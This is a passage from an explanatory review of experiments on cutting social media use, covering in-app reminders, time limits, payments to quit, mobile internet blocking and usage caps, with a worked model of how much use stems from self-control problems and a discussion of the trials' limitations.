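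A prompt that appears when an app opens can't help someone who opened it on purpose and then stayed too long. Mertens and colleagues tested Wellspent, an iPhone app that interrupts people while they are using other apps. Users pick the apps they find problematic and decide how long they can scroll, for example ten minutes, before a reminder fills the screen. They also choose how often the reminder returns, its tone and something they would rather be doing. They can dismiss the reminder and keep scrolling.

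The researchers randomly assigned 70 adults, mostly students and young professionals, to use Wellspent or carry on as usual. After a week of normal use, the reminders ran for one week and were then optional for another. By the end, 18 people (26%) had dropped out, and only 45 supplied usable screen-time records. Participants copied these records from their phones for the social media app each found most problematic.

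| Average minutes per day on that app | Week 1, no reminders | Week 2, reminders | Week 3, reminders optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellspent (21 people) | 77 | 54 | 46 |
| Control (24 people) | 59 | 59 | 63 |

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the reminders saved about 29 minutes a day. The averages in the table give 23 minutes in the second week and 35 in the third, after allowing for the change in the control group. But the Wellspent group happened to start 18 minutes higher than the control group, so regression to the mean could explain part of its fall. In the last week, the groups were only 17 minutes apart. The records covered only one app, so they can't show whether people scrolled elsewhere instead.

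The reminders had no clear effect on the trial's main outcome, a six-question scale of problematic social media use. People in the Wellspent group did become less likely to call their smartphone use problematic, but that result comes from a single question that the researchers hadn't registered in advance as an outcome. People's confidence that they could regulate their use rose in both groups, and rose slightly more in the control group, which had no reminders.

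*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* covers the same trial. Mertens and colleagues summarise its findings as no significant overall effect on well-being, mood or stress, but some reduction in stress among people whose phone use was most problematic at the start. As with one sec, the company behind the app is among the author affiliations.

After a third of the reminders, people closed the app within a minute. Some would have closed it then anyway, and the researchers had no record of how often people do so without a reminder. The group received 19,522 reminders in the second week, or about 80 a day per person. Participants complained of a bug that repeated reminders they had already dismissed, which may have inflated the count.

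The Danish Planning group also got a prompt during use, when their chosen time ran out. That happened in only about a tenth of visits, because people used an average of 27% of the time they had set. The authority suggests that setting a time makes people more aware of time. Participants may instead have set generous limits to avoid being interrupted, which would have made the reminder less useful.

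### Better timing or more effort

Prompts might irritate people less and work better if they appeared only when needed. The Danish records give a rough idea of how much timing matters. Across all three groups, people turned back at 24% of prompts between six and eight on weekday mornings and at 22% after midnight. During the autumn school holiday the rate was 20%, compared with 23% on ordinary weekdays. People were slightly more likely to turn back when they had somewhere to be, but the differences are too small to suggest that the time of day alone would identify the visits people regret.

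Wellspent lets users mark "danger zones", such as the hour before bed, when reminders become more prominent. Mertens and colleagues didn't test this feature separately, so its contribution to the 29 minutes is unknown. The time of day is also only a rough guide to why someone opens an app. A student may open Instagram at eleven at night to answer a friend or to put off going to sleep.

The Danish Planning group provides the closest test of a prompt that is harder to dismiss. The first prompt required only a time estimate and a tap to enter the app, and people turned back 23% of the time. The second appeared when they had used up their planned time and also required the small task to continue, and people stopped 44% of the time. The extra effort may have put them off, but more of them were probably ready to leave by then. The authority didn't give anyone the second prompt without the task.

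Reminders that are easy to ignore may quickly lose their effect. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested prompts built from the iPhone's own features. The prompts were easy to opt out of and added little friction, and participants began returning to their old pattern of use after a few days. The Danish teenagers also gave up on a visit most often on the first day and less often later, but their total use stayed down, perhaps because they were attempting fewer visits by then.

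### The price of annoyance

People in the Waiting group each saw about 30 six-second prompts a day, so they spent about three minutes waiting and saved more than an hour. But the app imposes the wait on every visit, including visits people have good reason to make. The Danish teenagers complained mainly about delays when they wanted to reply to someone quickly or share something with the people around them, and one called the wait stressful.

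In the Planning group, 71% of participants described taking part as a positive experience and 5% as a negative one. In the Waiting group, where use fell slightly more, 56% described it as positive and 10% as negative. Some participants were both annoyed and grateful, including one who found the constant deep breaths really annoying but felt they had helped a lot.

These volunteers received a gift card worth about €54 for finishing the study, so the low dropout rate of 8% is weak evidence of how many would keep the app without payment. In the Wellspent trial, 25 people (78%) left the reminders on in the optional week, but 33 of the 120 people who had volunteered never installed the app.

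Annoyance can also lead people to keep a tool but weaken it. One Wellspent user disliked getting reminders while enjoying social media in moderation, and lengthened the reminder interval whenever they wanted a longer session. They may have been sensibly correcting a limit that was too strict, or giving in to impulse. Other users wanted stricter controls, such as having to enter a code to unlock the app once they had gone over their limit.

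## Experiments with time limits and blocking

Software can close an app once its time is up, which some Wellspent users asked for. A limit like this is a commitment device. It has to be firm enough to stop people who want to keep scrolling, but they may delete it if it also stops them when they have a good reason to continue.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested time limits on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones between March and July 2020. They reported the results in *Digital Addiction* (2021), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2022. The estimate mentioned earlier, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from the same study.

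### Limits that people chose

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, which recorded the app on their screen every five seconds. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent a total of 153 minutes a day.

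After three weeks of logging, a randomly chosen 60% of participants got a feature for setting a daily limit on any app. A survey asked how long they wanted to spend on each of the six apps and encouraged them to enter those times as limits. Setting limits was optional and unpaid. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, then closed the app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, though most participants with the feature could ask for extra time.

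About 89% of the group at some point set a limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps than the control group, a 16% reduction. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the final week, so novelty can't explain much of the effect.

Partway through, the researchers also measured how much the group valued the limits by asking them to choose between keeping the feature for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money. A few participants, chosen at random, got what they had picked, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature, and a fifth would give up more than $10. This counts against the revealed-preference objection, because someone who always uses Instagram exactly as much as they want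 has no reason to pay for software that closes it.

### Paying people to stay away

Allcott and colleagues also offered a quarter of participants money to use the six apps less. They paid $50 for each hour that a person cut from their daily average over 20 days, up to $150, or $2.50 for each hour avoided. They assigned the payments independently of the limits, so some people had both.

The payments lasted only three weeks because they were mainly meant to measure habit. If using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, using it less for a while should leave them wanting it less after the payments stop. Participants learned of the payments three weeks in advance.

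| Three-week period | Payment group's daily use, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Payments announced but not started | 5 minutes lower (borderline significance) |
| Payments in force | 56 minutes lower (39%) |
| First three weeks after payments | 19 minutes lower |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes lower |

About a third of the reduction remained in the first three weeks after the payments, and about a fifth in the next three. Allcott and colleagues treat this as habit, but people may also have learned that they could do without Facebook, or lost touch with friends who had drawn them back to it.

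People predicted quite accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect, yet they hardly prepared for them. They could have made the paid weeks easier by starting to weaken the habit beforehand. The researchers calculate that people who took full account of their habits would have used the apps 16 minutes a day less in the period before the payments began. In the second half of that period, the actual difference was 2 minutes a day.

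The limits and the payments also had different side effects.

| | Limits | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on other phone apps | Up 12 minutes | No detectable change |
| Daily time on the same six apps on other devices (self-reported) | Up 4 minutes (borderline) | Down 8 minutes |
| Gap between actual and ideal phone use | 5 percentage points smaller | 9 percentage points smaller |
| Overall well-being | Up 0.04 standard deviations (not significant) | Up 0.09 standard deviations |

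About half of the time that limits removed from the six apps went to other apps on the same phone. People may have welcomed some of this shift, since they had chosen which apps to restrict and wanted slightly more time for music and podcasts. But their total phone use fell by less than the 22 minutes cut from the six apps. Allcott and colleagues don't know why the payments didn't cause a similar shift.

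Both groups became less likely to report using their phones mindlessly or for longer than they had intended. The Danish prompts saved more time than the limits without significantly changing how much control teenagers felt. Choosing one's own limits might help people feel in control, but the difference could also come from sample size, because most of the changes in the American survey were small and could easily have gone undetected in a study of 269 teenagers. The Americans also knew which treatment they had, which may have affected their answers.

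The improvement in well-being with payments came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

### How the model arrives at 31%

Over 12 weeks, the experiment measured how people responded to a tool they could partly evade. Allcott and colleagues built a model with three main parts to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems.

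The habit stock, s, is a running total of past use that fades over time. If x is the time a person spends on the apps in one three-week period, the stock at the start of the next period is:

next s = ρ(s + x)

The number ρ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means habits fade more slowly. Temptation, γ, measured in dollars per hour, is the extra pull people feel in the moment but wouldn't endorse beforehand. Naivety is how much people underestimate their future temptation.

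Before a period begins, the person values x hours of use a day at:

value = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

Here η is negative, so each additional hour is worth less than the one before. The ζ term makes the apps more attractive to someone with a stronger habit, while φ covers any direct benefit or harm from past use. The apps' basic appeal is ξ, and p is the price of an hour, normally zero but $2.50 while the payments ran. When the moment comes, temptation adds γx to this value. The person then chooses the x that makes the total as large as possible, which is:

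x = (ξ − p + γ + ζs) ÷ (−η)

This is the simpler of two versions of the model. It assumes that people ignore how today's use will affect their later habits, which roughly fits their failure to prepare for the payments. The fuller version gives almost the same result.

The experimental results supply the missing numbers. The payments lowered x by 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so −η is 2.50 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 2.68. In other words, raising the price of the apps by a dollar an hour cuts use by about 22 minutes a day. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes. If limits remove temptation completely, the temptation must have been as strong as a price cut that adds 24.3 minutes:

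γ = 2.68 × (24.3 ÷ 60) ≈ $1.09 per hour

A tax of $1.09 an hour would therefore reduce people's use to the level they would choose in advance. To measure naivety, the researchers asked the control group to predict their use over the next three weeks and rewarded accurate answers. On average, people guessed too low by 6.1 minutes a day, even though the survey had just told them their recent use. By the same conversion, 6.1 minutes is equivalent to $0.27 an hour, so people underestimated temptation by about a quarter. In the simpler model, naivety doesn't affect how much people use the apps, so it doesn't contribute to the 31%.

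Habit makes up the rest of the estimate. In the first three weeks after the payments, use was still down by 19.2 minutes, which is 0.343 of the original 55.9. A cut in one period therefore lowers use in the next by about a third as much. If only the latest cut mattered, the difference three weeks later would have been 0.343 × 19.2 ≈ 6.6 minutes, but it was 12.3. The other 5.7 minutes must come from what remained of the original cut, and this gives the rate at which habits fade:

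ρ = 5.7 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 0.297

Now suppose that temptation disappears for good. Use falls by 24.3 minutes at once, which weakens the habit, which lowers use further. When use settles down, each minute of the total cut is responsible for 0.343 ÷ (1 − 0.297) ≈ 0.488 minutes of further reduction through habit. The total cut, D, is therefore the original 24.3 minutes plus 0.488 of itself:

D = 24.3 + 0.488D

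D = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.488) ≈ 47.5 minutes a day

That is 31% of the 153 minutes people spent on the apps at the start, and Allcott and colleagues round it to 48 minutes.

### Half measured, half inferred

The limits directly produced about half of the 48 minutes. The other half depends on habit continuing to weaken, and the limits group showed no sign of this. Based on the numbers above, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and then 41 in the following periods, but it shrank slightly.

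Allcott and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded faster than their habits did, or that habits respond differently to payments than to self-control tools. If motivation faded, the 31% could still be right for a person without temptation, but it would overstate what limits can achieve. If the habit effect seen after the payments doesn't carry over to limits, the 31% is too high.

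The main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but people could often override them and still said they would have liked to use their phones less. When the researchers used those answers to estimate how much temptation remained, the estimate rose to 123 minutes a day. In the online appendix to *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report estimates from about 43 to 127 minutes, depending on the method. That range is wider than the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate, 34 to 75 minutes, so the choice of assumptions matters more than chance variation between participants. The size of the problem is still quite uncertain, but it isn't negligible under any of these methods.

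The financial loss per person is still small. It rises from almost nothing for the first minute beyond what someone would choose in advance to $1.09 an hour for the last, so the 24.3 extra minutes a day cost half that rate on average, or about 22 cents a day. Over three weeks this comes to $4.62, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. The two figures come from different parts of the experiment, so their agreement gives the model some support. The calculation leaves out any harm or benefit that builds up over a longer time.

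### People who need limits and people who don't

Individuals differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Their earlier paper put the first group at 26%. They inferred these differences from how strict a limit each person set, a method that may miss people who had a problem but didn't recognise it.

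At the start of the study, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. The limits and payments improved survey answers two to three times as much among people who had wanted to restrict their use or had scored high on an addiction questionnaire as among other participants. A strict limit for everyone would therefore inconvenience many people who have little to gain from it.

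The sample also affects how far the 31% applies to other people. Facebook and Instagram showed the adverts to almost 3.3 million users, of whom 26,101 clicked and 1,933 were included in the analysis. Two-thirds of those included had a college degree, compared with 30% of American adults. Giving more weight to under-represented groups raised the estimate from 48 to 52 minutes, but weighting can't correct for whatever makes people willing to let researchers log their phone use for 15 weeks.

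The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. The effect of the limits stayed fairly steady as the pandemic went on, and participants gave similar answers about their self-control when asked about 2019. A bigger concern is that feeds have changed since then. TikTok was not among the six apps, and short videos have since spread across the other platforms. The six also included web browsers, and all browser use counted, so the 31% is not strictly a figure for feeds.

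The guided set-up probably helped as well. At the start, only 5% of participants were using any app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded those people from the experiment. After a survey guided the others through choosing limits, almost nine in ten set one that would have made a difference. Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had less effect if people had needed to find it and set it up on their own.

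### Strict limits and flexible ones

Suppose someone limits Instagram to 30 minutes a day and reaches the limit at nine in the evening. On Monday they want to keep watching videos, which is what they set the limit to prevent. On Tuesday a friend is sending them directions to a party. If they can lift the limit immediately, they will do so on both evenings, but if they can't lift it at all, they won't see the directions. People who expect to need the app after reaching their limit may set a looser one or stop using limits.

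A delay might better distinguish the evening when someone wants more videos from the evening when they want directions. The person can ask for more time but has to wait for it. If the urge to watch fades within a few minutes, they may no longer want to continue when the wait ends, but they will still want the directions. The wait in the app one sec relies on a similar idea.

Allcott and colleagues randomly divided the participants with time limits into five equal groups. Depending on their group, they could override a limit immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Anyone who asked for more time had to say how many minutes they wanted. According to *Digital Addiction* (2020), the researchers' preregistered plan, the different delays should help show how long temptation lasts. If it passes quickly, a two-minute wait should work nearly as well as a 20-minute one. But a longer wait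 could also put people off overriding the limit simply because it is more of a nuisance, so the results would need careful interpretation.

The researchers left the comparison of delays for a separate paper with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, *Flexibility through Delay*, which was still in preparation in June 2026. Across the whole group, the limits people set would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier phone use if nobody had ever asked for more time, but use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people did ask. Some of those requests were presumably lapses and others sensible exceptions, but the totals don't distinguish between them.

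Strict limits did not measurably increase dropout. Among those who could not override a limit, 93% completed the last survey, compared with 95% of those who could override it immediately, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But participants would have lost $25 by leaving, and anyone who hated the limits could switch them off permanently and stay in the study. Only about 4% of the group switched them off, which suggests that most people found the limits bearable for 12 weeks.

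A smaller experiment by Ruru Hoong, *Self Control and Smartphone Use* (2021), had already studied limits that people can get around, which economists call soft commitment devices. Hoong encouraged people to adopt these tools and compared their actual social media use with what they had predicted and what they considered ideal. People used social media more than they had predicted or wanted, and the tools helped them use it less. Allcott and colleagues, who built on this design, describe the results as consistent with significant self-control problems.

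*GoalKeeper* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2019) compared warnings with lockouts in a four-week experiment with 36 people. Participants set a daily limit for their phones, and the app either warned them when they reached it or locked them out. Lockouts reduced use more than warnings, but they also caused more frustration and pressure, largely because people needed their phones for many different things. *LocknType* (2019) required 40 people to complete a small task before opening certain apps. Having to press a button after a pause put them off 13% of the time, while having to type 30 digits did so 48% of the time. However, typing 30 digits is just as tiresome for someone who has a good reason to open the app.

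### When a limit becomes an allowance

Time limits that only remind people may increase the use they are meant to reduce. In *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin. In most of them, people who set a time limit spent longer on the activity they were trying to restrict.

The controlled experiments involved more than 3,000 adults, who had five or six minutes to divide between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull task that paid, such as copying out text. Some had to set a time limit on the enjoyable activity, with a reminder when they reached it. They generally spent at least as long on it as people without a limit, even though this cost them money. Few of them noticed this. In one experiment, 51% thought the limit had reduced their time and only 8% correctly said it had increased it.

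The researchers suggest that people treat a limit as a budget. Someone who allows themselves $10 a month for coffee may feel free to spend all of it, even in months when they would otherwise have spent $6. Similarly, people with a four-minute limit on Pinterest felt entitled to four minutes. However, when the researchers randomly assigned people to choose from low limits (10 to 40 seconds), high limits (three to four minutes) or no limit, those with low limits did spend less time on the enjoyable activity than those with none.

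A field experiment on TikTok offers weaker support for this account. Nearly 300 adults used the app for two days, then set a limit with TikTok's own tool and used the app for two more days. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, although most people who chose it had been spending much less time than that. Only those who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes, cut their use. Everyone set a limit, so there was no control group, and the people who chose the lowest option may have been the most determined to cut down anyway.

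Several differences could explain why the limits in Phone Dashboard reduced use. The app closed when time ran out and stayed closed unless the person asked for more. The survey asked people how much time they wanted to spend, so most of their limits were lower than their current use. People also kept the limits for weeks, whereas someone with five minutes in a laboratory has little chance to form or break a habit. Neither study varied strictness and generosity together, so it isn't clear whether a generous limit would still backfire if the app enforced it. The budget explanation can't fully account for the results with reminders, because the Danish teenagers who planned their visits used only about a quarter of the time they had set.

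### Cutting off the mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger restriction in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*. They asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and people could go online on a computer. One randomly chosen group had the block for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so the second group served as a control for the first.

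Phone screen time roughly halved during the block. People also reported better mental health and well-being, and did better on a computer test of sustained attention. They spent more time exercising, being outdoors and meeting others in person, which may explain part of the improvement. The attention test is useful because it doesn't rely on self-report, although people may have tried harder once they expected to do well.

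Castelo and colleagues report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three main outcomes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 87.5% would improve on at least one if the block did nothing and each outcome were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). The better evidence is that people with the block improved more than those still waiting for it.

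The experiment is weak evidence about feeds in particular, because the block also removed email, maps and the web. Someone might concentrate better because they stopped scrolling through Instagram, or because work messages no longer reached them at dinner. People could still open the same feeds on a computer, but they had to sit down at one, much as the Oxford students had to take out a phone to see the news feed.

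All the participants had agreed to try the block, but only about a quarter had it switched on for at least ten of the 14 days. Some probably gave in to temptation, but people also had good reasons to lift the block, such as needing maps or a banking app.

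## Experiments that ask people to cut down or quit

Other researchers asked people to spend less time on social media, or paid them to quit for a few weeks, without using software to enforce the limit. They then recorded whether people complied. Most of these experiments were about mental health, so the researchers measured mood more often than perceived control.

### The 30-minute cap

The best-known of these experiments is *No More FOMO* (fear of missing out) by Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018). After a week of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned 143 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to two groups. One carried on as usual, and the other was asked to spend no more than 10 minutes a day on each of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat for three weeks.

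The students with the cap became less lonely than the others, and those who had started with many symptoms of depression ended with fewer. The groups did not differ on most other measures, including anxiety and self-esteem. Anxiety and fear of missing out fell in both groups. Hunt and colleagues thought this might be because students were keeping track of their own use.

Hunt suggested that students under the cap had fewer chances to compare themselves with others and more time for things that made them feel better about their lives, according to Medical Xpress' *Social media use increases depression and loneliness* (2018). The experiment didn't test this. Students could also have spent the saved time on Twitter or Reddit, which the cap didn't cover.

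In *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, Dolan (2026) reports that follow-up experiments in 2021 and 2023 again found that a cap reduced depression among the students who started with the most symptoms. The 2023 experiment used a one-hour cap.

### Four attempts to repeat the result

Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada then ran four experiments with a total of 873 young adults. They preregistered all four, putting their design and planned analysis on public record before collecting data, and published the results in *Clinical Psychological Science* in 2026.

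The first three experiments took place in late 2022 and involved 644 people under 30 in Canada, the United States and Britain. All used social media every day and had an iPhone, which logs the time spent in each app. They sent the researchers screenshots of these logs every week. After a week of normal use, some carried on as usual, while the researchers asked others to limit their three main social media apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks.

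Each experiment also tested a variation that might plausibly matter:

- In the first, with 190 undergraduates, one group had the 30-minute cap and could interact only with people they knew offline. Another had a cap of three hours, to check whether simply monitoring one's use improves well-being.
- The second compared people who mostly used their real names and photos online with people who stayed largely anonymous. None of its 213 participants were students.
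- In the third, with 241 people, one group applied the cap to the three apps they thought affected their mental health most. These were largely the apps they already used most.

Participants in the experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media. Those given a 30-minute cap cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes compared with the control groups. Of the 346 people in the capped groups who supplied later data, 10% stayed under 30 minutes in at least one week, and fewer than 5% did so in two or more. No version of the cap meaningfully improved well-being.

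In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the cap to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of the people with the cap never kept to it during the 21 days, and only two kept to it every day. The capped group's use was not significantly lower than the control group's, and their well-being was no better.

### Why the cap seemed to work in 2018

| | Hunt and colleagues | Bradley and colleagues, first three experiments |
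|---|---|---|
| Participants | 143 students at one university | 644 students and non-students |
| Social media use beforehand | About 1 hour a day | Nearly 3 hours a day |
| Cut needed to reach 30 minutes | About half | About five-sixths |
| Preregistered | No | Yes |
| Participants knew their group | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on well-being | Less loneliness, and less depression among the most depressed | No meaningful improvement |

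The same 30-minute cap was a much bigger demand in 2022. A student who uses social media for an hour a day has to give up half an hour to meet it, but someone who uses it for three hours has to give up two and a half, which may include most of their contact with friends and much of their entertainment.

Because so few people kept to the cap, the new experiments can't show whether a large cut would improve well-being. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cutting 150 minutes a day improves mood by 0.3 standard deviations and that smaller cuts help in proportion. A cut of 20 minutes would then improve mood by 0.04. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect:

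16 ÷ 0.04² = 10,000

With a few hundred participants, Bradley and colleagues would probably have detected no effect even if a large cut in use helped a good deal. But their result still counts against recommending the cap. A university that tells its students to keep to 30 minutes needs to know how that advice affects all of them, including those who ignore it.

The 2018 result may also have been partly luck, since the experiment was small, measured many outcomes and found an improvement in depression only in a subgroup. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, adds that without preregistration, the researchers' expectations could have influenced the result. Ferguson is a psychologist and a prominent critic of the view that social media harms young people. His point is a reason to give more weight to the later experiments, though it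 doesn't show that Hunt and colleagues did anything wrong.

### Volunteers who wanted to cut down

Howard sees no reason to expect a cap to work for young adults who aren't especially motivated to change. *Taking a Break* (Coyne and Woodruff, 2023), a small trial, suggests that motivated people do better. Its participants were 43 kinesiology students at a Canadian university who used social media for at least an hour a day and wanted to change their habits for their health. iPhone logs showed that 31 of them (72%) kept to 30 minutes a day for two weeks.

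These 31 students slept better, felt less stressed and more satisfied with life, and scored lower on questionnaires about social media addiction. But the study had no control group, and the researchers analysed only those who had kept to the cap, so the averages left out people who found it unbearable. In interviews, students described switching to other screens during the two weeks and bingeing on social media afterwards.

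Trials with distressed young people have also been more encouraging. Dolan (2024) reports in *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues* that a cap of one hour a day for three weeks reduced depression, anxiety and fear of missing out in one such trial. In *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, Dolan (2026) describes a similar result for loneliness. People who feel bad may have more to gain from a cap, or more reason to keep to it.

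Evidence from people who chose to cut down is weaker, because some may have done so when they were already feeling better. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) describes a study of 2,358 Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media several times a day and reported depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems. Of those who had cut down to once a day or less after one year, 57% no longer had all four problems after two years, compared with 49% of those who hadn't cut down.

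### Paying people to quit

Far more people comply when they are paid than when they are only asked. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks around the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% would do it for less than $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to deactivate for $102 or to keep using Facebook as a control group. Checks of public profile pages showed that over 90% of the paid group stayed off.

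Quitting freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People said they spent more time offline, for example watching television alone or seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. An index of well-being covering happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Answers to short daily text messages about well-being were also more positive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

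A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the same project with Meta that tested chronological feeds. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27% for staying off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks.

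During those five weeks, about 90% of people in the control groups used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15–20% of those paid to stay off. At the end, people reported how much of the time in the previous four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

| Effect of deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
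| Daily time on that platform's app | Down 37 minutes | Down 20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | Down 9 minutes | No significant change |

The Facebook effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

Both effects are small. Deactivating Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. On a five-step happiness scale from "never" to "all of the time", it raised the average rating by 0.053 of a step. That is equivalent to about 5 people in 100 moving up one step, such as from "sometimes" to "often", and everyone else staying the same. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, four or five times as much as deactivating Facebook did.

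Quitting may help some groups more than others. Among women aged 18 to 24, quitting Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group defined by age and sex. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be tested again.

The table also shows that about three-quarters of the time people saved on Facebook went to other phone apps, as did all of the time they saved on Instagram. The 2018 participants had reported using other social media less, but these 2020 figures come from software that tracked the phones of more than a quarter of the participants. The 2020 experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about how people would feel without any feeds.

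### Adjusting for people who don't comply

Some people took the offer to deactivate and then logged back in. Leaving them out would spoil the comparison, because those who stay off may differ from those who don't. The 2020 experiment therefore kept everyone in the group they were assigned to and scaled up the result:

effect of quitting = difference in mood between the groups ÷ difference in how far they stayed off

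For Facebook, the denominator was 0.87. It would have been 1 if everyone paid to stay off had done so completely. An effect of 0.060 therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.052 between the groups. The method assumes that the offer affected mood only by getting people to quit, but the larger payment might also have cheered people up a little.

The same calculation would be of little use for the 30-minute cap. Bradley and colleagues' participants made at most about a fifth of the required reduction, and dividing by a fifth would multiply both the estimated effect and its uncertainty by five.

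### Expecting to feel better

A drug trial can give its control group a pill that looks the same as the real one, but people who quit Instagram for an experiment know that they have quit. People who have heard that social media is depressing may feel better after a week without it partly because they expect to. Such expectancy effects may also be why the Oxford students who got only a white background reported less overuse.

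Logging people's use doesn't solve this problem, because they still report their own mood. *Social media detox and youth mental health* logged young adults' use and offered them a week's break from social media. Participants chose to take the break and might have expected it to help. Ferguson argued that they knew how they were supposed to behave and probably changed their answers to match, according to HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health*.

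The same doubt applies to *The Effect of Self-Monitoring Limited Social Media Use on Psychological Well-Being*, in which Faulhaber, Lee and Gentile randomly assigned 230 American students to a 30-minute cap on social media or to normal use for two weeks. Those with the cap became less anxious, depressed and lonely. Gentile told The Hospitalist that even students who went over the cap benefited if they had cut back. A modest cut may be enough to help, but students trying to improve their habits might have felt better regardless of their recorded use.

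Preregistration doesn't prevent expectancy effects either, because it limits what researchers can do with the data but doesn't change what participants believe. A better control group can help. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, everyone had signed up to deactivate and did so for at least a week, so both groups saw themselves as taking part in the same kind of study, although they still knew how long they had stayed off.

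Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024), in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, randomly assigned students with iPhones to restrict all their smartphone use, only social media, their use of water, or nothing, for about eight days. The last two groups served as controls. The analysis covered 338 people. Students who restricted all smartphone use reported more life satisfaction, a greater sense of autonomy, and less loneliness and stress than the controls. Those who restricted only social media became more mindful but also reported more negative emotion.

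Using less water takes effort, so this control helps rule out the satisfaction of sticking to a difficult task as the explanation. But few students would expect it to make them happier, so it doesn't fully account for their expectations about phones. Comparing the two phone groups is more informative, because students could reasonably have expected to benefit from giving up social media too, yet those who did so reported little improvement. Expectation alone therefore can't easily explain the gains from restricting the whole phone. Those gains also resemble the improvement when people blocked mobile internet altogether, though the researchers weakened the comparison by excluding students who said they hadn't restricted anything.

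### Combining the trials

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. According to Dolan, one from 2025 pooled 32 randomised trials and found that restricting social media modestly improved subjective well-being, though results varied across aspects of mental health. Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 studies found an average effect that was not statistically different from zero.

In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's data by length of restriction and concluded that restrictions of at least a week improved mental health, while shorter ones made it worse. A very short break may well leave people feeling cut off before they have found anything else to do. In three experiments described by Walsh and colleagues, people who gave up social media for a day felt less connected to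 others and less satisfied with their day. However, Thrul and colleagues divided the studies by length after the results were known, and the three-week caps in Bradley and colleagues' experiments did not help.

The number of participants matters as well as the length of the experiment. Allcott and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations, and both the smallest and the largest came from studies of about 150 people or fewer. The average, weighted toward the more precise studies, was 0.11, about twice the effect in the much larger 2020 experiment. Journals may be more likely to publish small studies when their results are striking.

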